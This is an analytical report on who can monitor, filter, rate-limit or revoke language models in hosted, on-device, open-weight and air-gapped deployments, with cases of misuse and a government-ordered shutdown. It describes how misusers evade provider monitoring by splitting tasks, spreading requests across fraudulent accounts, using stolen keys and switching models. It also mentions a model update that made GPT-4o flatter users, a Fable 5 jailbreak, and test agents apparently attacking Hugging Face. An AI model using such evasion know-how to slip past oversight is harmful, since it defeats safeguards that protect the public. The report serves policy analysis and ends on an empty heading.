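# On-device and offline language models and the loss of provider-side monitoring and revocation

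## Four ways to deploy a language model and who controls each

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a translation, code, or an instruction to another program. Most people use these models through services like ChatGPT or Claude, which run them on servers that a company owns or rents. The user's phone or browser only sends and receives the text. A growing number of models run elsewhere, on phones and laptops, on the servers of the firm using them, or on military networks with no link to the internet. People often use "on-device", "local" and "offline" interchangeably for these models, but each term describes something different about who can see what the model does and who can stop it.

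A company that owns a language model mostly owns a file of numbers, billions of them for a large model. Training adjusts these numbers until the program produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of researchers, calls them weights and defines inference as the process in which a trained model generates outputs from an input. It puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference costs far less. *Our Own Jev* (2026), a paper about an in-house system for judging recorded sessions, reports that a large model takes 1.77 seconds to read one session and write a verdict, at a cost of well under a cent. Nearly everyone is therefore unable to afford training, but anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model.

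### One request, two routes

Suppose a lawyer pastes a client's contract into an app to get a summary, and the app uses a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers. The app's company sees the text first. It may not be the company that made the model, since many apps pass requests on through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another). The text then crosses the network in encrypted form. Her internet company cannot read it, but can see when her machine contacts the service and how much it sends, and could block the connection. *AVEC* (2025), a proposal for protecting queries sent from a device to a remote model, includes such traffic observers among its adversaries. On the provider's servers, software checks her account, a filter (often a smaller model) may examine the prompt, the large model runs, and another filter may examine the answer before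 it goes back. The provider can record the whole exchange. If the provider rents its servers, their owner could switch them off.

The same lawyer could run a model on her laptop. She would first download the weights, and the site offering them could detect or refuse the download. She would then load the file with a program such as Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on such installations, describes how Ollama accepts requests at a fixed address on the user's machine. Her prompt goes to that address, software puts it in the format the model requires, and the laptop computes the summary. She could do this offline, for instance on a plane. The app company, the internet company and the model's developer are not involved and cannot interrupt the process.

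Other people may still see the contract. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) traces a prompt through this local software's model-loading code, parsers, memory, application storage and an interface that several programs may share. Each component copies, keeps or exposes the text in its own way. An employer who administers the laptop, or a malicious program on it, might get the prompt through any of them. Ollama can also forward requests to cloud-hosted models, so using a local program does not guarantee that inference is local.

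### The four arrangements

A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, whatever access the provider grants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access through a single app, through an API, and to fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples. In all three cases, customers send requests to the model but never receive its weights.

With a vendor-managed on-device model, the weights sit on the user's phone or computer, but the maker of the device or its operating system installs them and replaces them when it chooses. Apple's on-device model, for example, is available to app developers through an interface named FoundationModels. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits the errors of a model reached through that interface. The auditors did not log which model build or operating system version they tested, and they warn that the model's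 behaviour may change across updates.

When a developer has published a model's weights and a user runs them on their own machine, the user, not the developer, decides which version to run, for how long and with what modifications. *Our Own Jev* shows why an organisation might want this. The team rejected a hosted service partly because its sessions would have left the organisation and partly because a provider can change a hosted model while people depend on it. Running the model in-house let the team fix the exact version, down to a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). This stability also means that the developer cannot intervene.

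The remaining arrangement is the isolated deployment, in which a closed model runs on a customer's network that the provider cannot reach. Google made its Gemini models generally available in this form in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google advertises the equipment as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google also offers a "connected" version that runs on the customer's premises but is not isolated, because Google manages the hardware, which plugs into the customer's local network.

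Anthropic's work for the US military is the best-documented case because a lawsuit put the details on record. The Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) has used special Claude models since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these models have a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene in what the model does. Anthropic's usage policy binds the department only by contract, and the company cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses the model.

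### The provider's four powers

Four powers matter for the comparison. Monitoring means the provider collects and reviews prompts, outputs and account behaviour. Filter updates let the provider change what its filters block, at any time and for everyone. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can make in a given period. Revocation withdraws access from one user or all users.

*Structured access* (2022) explains why these powers belong to hosted models. It acknowledges that a developer can build restrictions into software that runs locally, but argues that the cloud has an advantage in what it calls procedural controls. The developer sets rules about use, watches whether users follow them, and blocks those who do not. In one example, an app developer promises to build a narrow chatbot but quietly makes it more open-ended. The company that serves the model could in theory notice this from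 the prompts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) also ties user tracking and rate limiting to cloud access.

Revocation also depends on monitoring, since a provider that can't see how its model is used has little idea whom to cut off. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to the company running its models itself.

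In this comparison, a provider keeps a power if it can use that power without the user's cooperation. The power is weakened if it works only through software on the user's device or only once the device connects, and lost if the provider can only ask the user to cooperate.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Filter updates | Rate limits | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
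| Vendor-managed on-device model | Weakened: prompts need not reach the vendor | Weakened: changes wait for a software update | Weakened: only software on the device can count requests | Weakened: the device must connect and take the change |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Isolated deployment of a closed model | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost, apart from rights under the contract |

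"Kept" means that a power remains available, not that it always works. Filters on hosted models fail fairly often against people trying to defeat them, and a provider can overlook misuse in its own logs. The marks for vendor-managed models are the least certain because they depend heavily on how each vendor builds its software. One phone maker might collect usage reports and require regular check-ins, while another might do neither.

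*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor or moderate use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. A developer can work with download sites to stop further copies, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nothing ensures that anyone will install it.

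Isolated deployments get the same marks even though the model is closed and the customer has signed an agreement. Under the agreement, Anthropic knows who its customer is, could sue over a breach, and could decline to supply the next version, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who is running it. But suing and withholding the next version are remedies after a breach, and a provider that cannot see how its model is used will struggle to learn of one.

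### On-device, offline and open-weight

"On-device" describes where inference happens, "offline" whether the system has an outside connection, and "open-weight" whether anyone may hold a copy of the weights. A system can fit any one of these labels without fitting the other two.

Apple's model, running on a phone that is online all day, is on-device but neither open-weight nor offline. Apple does not publish the weights for general use, and it can replace the model over the phone's connection.

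Gemini on Google's air-gapped racks runs offline, but in a server room rather than on a personal device. Air-gapped means physically cut off from outside networks, and Google says the installation does not require a connection to Google Cloud. The weights remain proprietary.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is open-weight but doesn't have to run on-device or offline. The full model needs several servers in a data centre (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Local AI Governance*), although compressed versions run on expensive home computers. Many people therefore use open-weight models over the internet. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3 as available through third-party APIs. Customers of these services are in effect using a hosted model, because the hosting company can log their prompts, cap their requests and close their accounts. DeepSeek has no control over the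 hosting company's copy.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has sole control of the model. Whether anyone else gains control of a copy depends on where that copy runs. As this last case shows, an open-weight model can still be controlled, although public debate tends to equate "open-weight" with "uncontrolled".

### Who else can stop a model

The table covers only the provider, but the operator and the state might also hold a remote override, the ability to stop a system or change what it does from somewhere else. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model for its own purposes. It can always switch off a machine within reach, but doing so from a distance depends on its own link to the machine. The same problem arises when a weapon loses radio contact. The state can order a hosted provider to cut off a customer, or block the network route to a foreign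 service. With a local model, it has to find the operator, unless it is the operator itself.

The dispute over Claude involved all three. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions from its contract with the Department of War, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. To the extent that order worked, it worked through the agencies that operated the models, and Anthropic did not have to do anything. Anthropic could not have stopped the military from using Claude. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch" for it. A company in litigation has reason to say so, but by August the point was no longer in dispute. The government had backed away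 from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access, and the district court ruled that the ban and the related measures were unlawful retaliation.

On September 25 a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different statute. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

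That worry is consistent with the finding that Anthropic has no access, because the refusals a model learns in training are stored in its weights and need no signal from its maker. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A provider can thus shape a model's behaviour long after losing access to it, but it cannot carry out an override, which is a new decision about a particular user on a particular day.

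### The assumption of the visible data centre

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, argues in his review that regulators and safety researchers have implicitly assumed hosted deployment, in which models run in large data centres belonging to identifiable companies that can monitor use, enforce restrictions and repair faults immediately. That assumption fails for models on personal computers. He distinguishes this problem from the familiar argument about open models, because an open model in a data centre still requires investment and a physical presence that authorities can find. An open model on a laptop requires neither, nor does it need a constant internet connection.

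Sokhansanj seems right about what policy takes for granted, but his account is weaker as a measure of the resulting harm. He acknowledges that misuse of local models is hard to trace, that research has concentrated on closed frontier models, and that his argument about risk relies on extrapolating from them. His contrast between "cloud AI" and "local AI" also leaves little room for arrangements in between. A vendor-managed model runs on a personal device, but a known company can still change it. When Claude runs on an isolated military network, its operator and maker are both identifiable, but Anthropic cannot see how it is used. Anthropic therefore could not follow a rule requiring it to monitor its customers' use of Claude there, even if an inspector could easily find the servers.

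## How a provider monitors, filters and limits a hosted model

Anthropic can monitor its models on its own servers in ways that it cannot on a military network. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. A ban is the last step in a process that begins when a customer signs up, and each step depends on the provider hosting the model.

### From sign-up to ban

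A customer of a hosted model needs an account or an API key, a long password that a program sends with every request. The provider therefore usually holds an email address, payment details and the network addresses the requests come from, and it can use these records before anyone reads a prompt. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its systems can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. Users who fail the check lose their account and their access to the model.

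The provider can also keep prompts and answers, for a period that depends on the product and the contract, and this text can reveal a lot about what users are doing. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts whose operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their own influence campaigns. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told WXXI News in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI still had to check the reports against other evidence, because the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

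A filter checks an exchange while it is under way, typically by scoring the prompt or partly written answer for how likely it is to involve, say, weapons or hacking. The server blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold the provider has chosen. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Users cannot remove a filter that runs on the provider's server, but they could delete the same filter if it ran on their own laptop.

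A single exchange often contains too little information to show misuse, so providers also analyse activity across many accounts afterwards. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account records and tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. It recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of analysis requires the records of many users in one place.

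Human reviewers then decide what the pattern means. In the chikungunya case, the filter had already blocked every exchange connected with the request, but reviewers noticed that a military research institute was to do the work and opened an investigation. It led them to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Reviewers need the stored text and the account's history, though the first lead can come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a Cambodian fraud ring that began with a tip from WhatsApp.

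After a review, the provider can warn the customer, ban accounts, change a filter, or share what it knows with the police, other companies and the victims. Warnings and police reports depend on central serving only for evidence, but a ban depends on it directly because the provider enforces the ban by refusing further requests.

### How quickly providers have acted

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*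 (2025). The ten days cover only the response after detection. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts or when the campaign began, so its disclosure does not show how long the group had worked unnoticed.

The scale of the attack seems to have exposed the group. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and at its peak the attack involved thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic attributes the eventual detection to how sustained the attack was. A group that worked more slowly might have avoided detection for longer.

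Anthropic's 2026 disclosure on biology covers five cases, all involving working scientists, and the company does not allege that any of them meant harm. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert platform in the same month that the filter caught the chikungunya request, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was developing it again under new identities within weeks. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical, because filters on its stronger models had limited the researcher to two weak ones.

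OpenAI publishes less detail about timing and numbers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, but does not give the number of accounts in each. Most of the resulting posts attracted little or no visible engagement.

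OpenAI's October 8, 2026 report covers the Russian accounts and an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to news outlets under seven invented bylines. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026, but did not disclose the number of accounts. If ChatGPT helped with the earliest articles, the group used it for more than a year before the ban.

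Google similarly lists filters, protections inside the model and the disabling of accounts among its measures against misuse of its Gemini models. After the misuse described in its September 2026 threat report, it blocked the accounts and projects involved and used the findings to tighten its filters, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל* (Hebrew for "Google"). Its next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 16, 2026, covers the resale of unauthorised access to advanced models, which weakens every account-based safeguard. Criminals resell this access through underground services, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

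| Case | When | Accounts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Detected mid-September 2025 | Undisclosed | Ten days of investigation and bans after detection |
| Covert platform for life scientists (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Undisclosed | Bans in the same month; operator back within days |
| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | Other customers' stolen API keys | Campaign ran for a month |
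| Iranian invented journalists (CNA) | Articles from July 2025 to October 2026 | Undisclosed | Ban made public October 8, 2026 |

All of these figures come from the companies, which choose the cases and can publish whatever makes them look good. The figures also leave out misuse that nobody caught. A rising number of bans could mean better detection or more abuse, and outsiders cannot tell which.

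### Rate limits and filter updates

The provider's servers enforce a rate limit by counting the requests from each account or API key and rejecting any beyond the cap until the minute or day ends. Some caps limit spending or tokens instead, tokens being the word fragments a model reads and writes. Providers use caps largely to share out computing capacity and control bills, but a cap also limits how much someone misusing the model can obtain before anyone notices.

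If a provider allows each account *r* requests a day and takes *d* days to detect a misuser, one account can obtain at most *r* × *d* answers. Halving the cap reduces this maximum as much as halving the detection time, and is much easier. However, a misuser can choose how many accounts to use, and with *n* accounts the maximum rises to *n* × *r* × *d*.

Some misusers spread their requests across thousands of accounts. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, too few for any workable cap to stop. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500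 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A programmer running an agent all day might generate as many. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Rate limits therefore depend on the account analysis described above. A provider that can tell that 5,380 accounts belong to one customer can apply one shared limit to all of them. On a private machine, the only limit is the speed of the hardware, and the owner can buy more hardware.

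Filter updates are more powerful. Since every request passes through the provider's servers, a new filter applies to every user's next request, and users don't have to download anything or consent to the change. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its filters for cyberattacks. After six cases involving conventional weapons, including a missile programme in Yemen, it added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Misuse by a few people therefore changed the service for all Claude users.

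The provider still chooses where to apply a filter, and Anthropic has applied stricter ones to its stronger models. It had judged its older models well below the level at which they could help a skilled person do dangerous biology, so it gave them looser filters, and the bird flu researcher ended up using those models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When the safeguards spoiled the results, its employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they judged those safeguards to be weaker. Updating a filter on one model can therefore push misuse to another model or another company.

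### Misuse that looks ordinary, and honest work that looks like misuse

The GTG-1002 operators divided their attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. A Chinese app studio posed a similar problem for Anthropic. It ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and in two weeks of April 2026 these personas talked to at least 25,000 users who thought they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, many of which it could tie to known networks of fraudulent accounts.

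When someone uses a stolen API key, the provider's records attribute the activity to an innocent customer. The hacktivist in the table ran the whole campaign on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. If the provider cancels a stolen key, it also interrupts the owner's business.

A provider cannot monitor what users do after they leave its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some operators use different companies' models at different stages of their work. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group's accounts, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude, so the ban could not take the toolkit away.

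Filters also block people with good reasons to ask. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would flag about ten malicious and 1,000 harmless conversations in every million. About 99 per cent of its flags would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever misuse is rare. Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation misses more misuse, while lowering it annoys more customers. The provider can also pay people to read the flagged conversations, but this takes time and intrudes on innocent users.

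In some fields, such as biology, a better filter might not solve the problem. In two of Anthropic's five cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. The filter let most of this work through, as intended, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that no filter can both permit the beneficial work and prevent the harmful work in such highly technical fields, because a request's text does not reliably reveal its purpose. It now argues that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

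That conclusion favours companies that keep their models on their own servers, but the reasoning behind it seems sound. A provider that cannot infer a user's intent from a request has to rely on other information, such as the user's employer or track record. To check this information, the provider has to require accounts and be able to refuse them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, intruders attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI later found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which it had been running in a test of hacking ability. When Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate the attack, false positives in their safeguards blocked the work, so the company turned to open-weight models.

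People investigating a break-in have to examine the intruders' commands and code. If they paste these into a hosted model, the filter receives much the same text that an attacker might submit. An open-weight model on the investigators' own hardware runs without a provider's filter and keeps the evidence, which may include passwords and customer data, inside the company.

Supporters of hosted models could argue, probably rightly, that Hugging Face needed a trusted-user programme and that such a well-known company would have qualified for one. But the vetting has to happen before the emergency, and many smaller victims would not have thought to apply. One case is not enough to establish how often filters get in defenders' way, but this one shows that losing the provider's control can benefit the people whom the control was supposed to protect.

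Attackers can also run open-weight models outside a commercial provider's monitoring. Citing Google's September findings, ynet reported that the Chinese espionage group UNC6508 breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and installs open-weight models there. The victim pays for the computing. OpenAI found that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises locally deployed Chinese open-weight models. Yet the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI banned in June had used ChatGPT, and the company could not tell why. One guess is that convenience or better quality outweighed the risk of being caught.

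### Hosted models that the provider does not watch

A provider that hosts a model can monitor its use, but it can agree to give up some of that monitoring. Banks, hospitals and law firms often do not want another company to store their documents. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider discards the prompt and the answer after responding. It still knows who the customer is and how much they use, and it can filter exchanges as they happen, enforce rate limits and end the service. Some contracts let the provider keep a filter's results while discarding the text.

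When a service retains no data, the provider's reviewers cannot reread a suspicious exchange or compare it with earlier ones. The covert platform for life scientists used a zero-retention service, which hid what the scientists were asking. Anthropic seems to have learned as much as it did because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. After the bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic now counts data retention among the conditions for offering advanced biology capabilities safely, which would mean that some scientific customers cannot have both full capability and full confidentiality.

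Zero retention depends on the provider's promise not to store text, and the provider could technically start storing it again the next day. Private cloud inference builds this protection into the design of the servers. Apple announced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a user's phone. The phone first checks that a server is running software that Apple has published for outside inspection, then encrypts the request so that only such servers can open it. The server computes the answer, sends it back and deletes the data. The design gives Apple's staff no way to read the request during this process. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and single-use credentials authorize the phone without identifying its owner.

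Apple can still control this service despite the privacy rules. It can build the server software to filter every request, even though no one at Apple reads them. It can replace the model or the filter for all users by publishing new software. It can also cap use by limiting the number of credentials it issues, or shut the service down.

However, the monitoring described in the previous section is impossible, because there are no stored prompts to analyze across accounts or give to human reviewers. Apple could in principle refuse credentials to one account, but it would have no record of what that account had asked, so it would need a complaint or a police request to know whom to refuse. A group like GTG-1002, whose individual tasks all looked legitimate, would be very hard to find on such a service.

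## How access to a hosted model is withdrawn

The narrowest way for a provider to withdraw a hosted model is to refuse one account's requests. It can also roll the model back to an earlier version, retire it, or switch it off for everyone. These methods are technically similar because each request names a model, and the provider's servers select which weights, if any, process it. They differ in whom they affect and how much warning people get.

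A ban affects one customer and leaves the model unchanged. Providers mostly ban people for misuse, but they can drop a customer for other reasons. OpenAI set November 12, 2026 as the end date for API access by Cursor, a programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company behind it. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract, according to the investor Tunguz.

In a rollback, the provider replaces a model's weights with an earlier version, and users keep their access. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day, and users who liked the flattering version could not keep it.

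Before retiring a model, a provider usually announces the date it will be shut down, so customers have time to test a replacement. A provider can also switch a model off for everyone without notice. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that in June 2026 a government order forced a provider to do this to a generally available model for the first time.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

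At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its other models running.

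The order was based on nationality, and it affected Americans too because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A network address suggests a user's location but not their nationality. Blocking foreign addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export."

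Checks on account holders could also have missed indirect use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that foreign employees can use a model through internal tools and agents that send requests on their behalf. In that case, Anthropic might see only one API key belonging to an American company.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had the stronger filters. One practical explanation is that a short list of known customers avoids the identity problem raised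 by a model open to the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique at issue in over 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. Those requests then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

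### The dispute over the reason

Lutnick's letter gave a different reason for the shutdown from the one mostly argued about in public. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation he cited an odd choice, since it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries but the order covered all foreign nationals. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

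The public argument was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling a working cyber weapon, while Anthropic described it as asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

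Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If so, switching off Fable 5 took little away from an attacker. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and its tests covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They do not rule out that a better jailbreak would have given attackers more of the underlying model's hacking ability.

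The government's account is also incomplete. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since an official may consider the remaining risk too high even with strong safeguards, but the factual basis for the order is unclear. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

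It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives only text. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as its release. The department's best reply may be that a rival can train its own model on enough of Claude's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek has done. The essay responds by analogy that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can often reconstruct the source code from it.

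### What the shutdown shows about revocation

Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 pm Eastern on June 12, and a minute later the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. The cut-off came four hours and 38 minutes after the letter. Anthropic presumably spent much of that time deciding what to do, because the switch from replies to errors took at most a minute for Willison.

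The shutdown was also close to complete. Paying customers, Anthropic's own staff and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, all lost access. Customers had no copies for Anthropic to recover, whereas a developer that publishes its weights loses control of them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But Anthropic could not recall anything users had already produced with Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to check whether any intermediary was still routing requests to the suspended models.

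Anthropic could switch off one account or all of them, but not a group of people it had no way to recognise. If a policy relies on revocation to stop a particular kind of user, a provider that cannot identify those users has to cut off everyone.

Restoring the models was technically easy because the weights had never left the servers, and Anthropic needed only a day after the controls ended. The negotiations caused the delay, and the restored public service was more restricted than before.

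### What it cost customers

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". That is hard to accept at face value, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Opus 4.8 still worked. Legion's stronger argument was that competitors could pull ahead while it waited. It dropped the suit after access returned, so the court never assessed either argument.

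The damage elsewhere probably depended on how companies connected their products to Claude. Software that automatically adopted the newest model would have moved to Fable 5 on release and then failed on Friday night, unless its developers had provided a fallback. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company may have to review its customer commitments, validation procedures and data rules before switching to a substitute model. A hospital supplier that had validated one model for summarising records, for example, might not be allowed to use another the next morning.

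### Calls to run models elsewhere

Many European politicians and officials treated the shutdown as proof that they depended on Washington. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, called it a further step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. The Decoder quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, as saying the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* demanded an immediate summit on the subject.

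These were mainly calls for European models and European data centres. A European company or government would control access to a European hosted model and could still withdraw it. That might satisfy a government, but a company worried about any outsider stopping its work would need to run the model itself.

Some developers advertised this possibility at once. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which companies could download and run on their own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the timing of such releases was no coincidence. The shutdown could have affected only the timing and advertising, because a competitive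 model takes longer than a few days to train.

Evidence that the shutdown led companies to move to local models is weaker. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported renewed interest in models that companies can run in-house. Fortune (2026) found that Chinese models held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but its figures covered the week that ended with the shutdown. The rankings also do not measure local use, because OpenRouter's customers use the models over the internet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* attributes the move to open models largely to cost, and the companies it discusses often rent them from hosting firms.

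### The continuity argument

A company that holds a model's weights can keep using that exact version if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms, retires the model or receives a government order. This argument for local models holds regardless of how many companies switched in June. A state could still forbid the company to run the model, but it would have to enforce the ban against that company directly.

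Fable 5's weights were not for sale, so a company that wanted this protection would have had to run a different, possibly weaker model and pay for the hardware and staff. For most office work, that would have cost more than using Opus 4.8 for nineteen days. The argument for a local model is much stronger for a service that cannot tolerate an interruption and can manage with a modest model, such as software that sorts emergency calls. A company can also pay several hosts to serve the same open-weight model, so that no single host can stop its work, or use a hosted model every day and keep a tested local one in reserve.

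### Who should hold the switch

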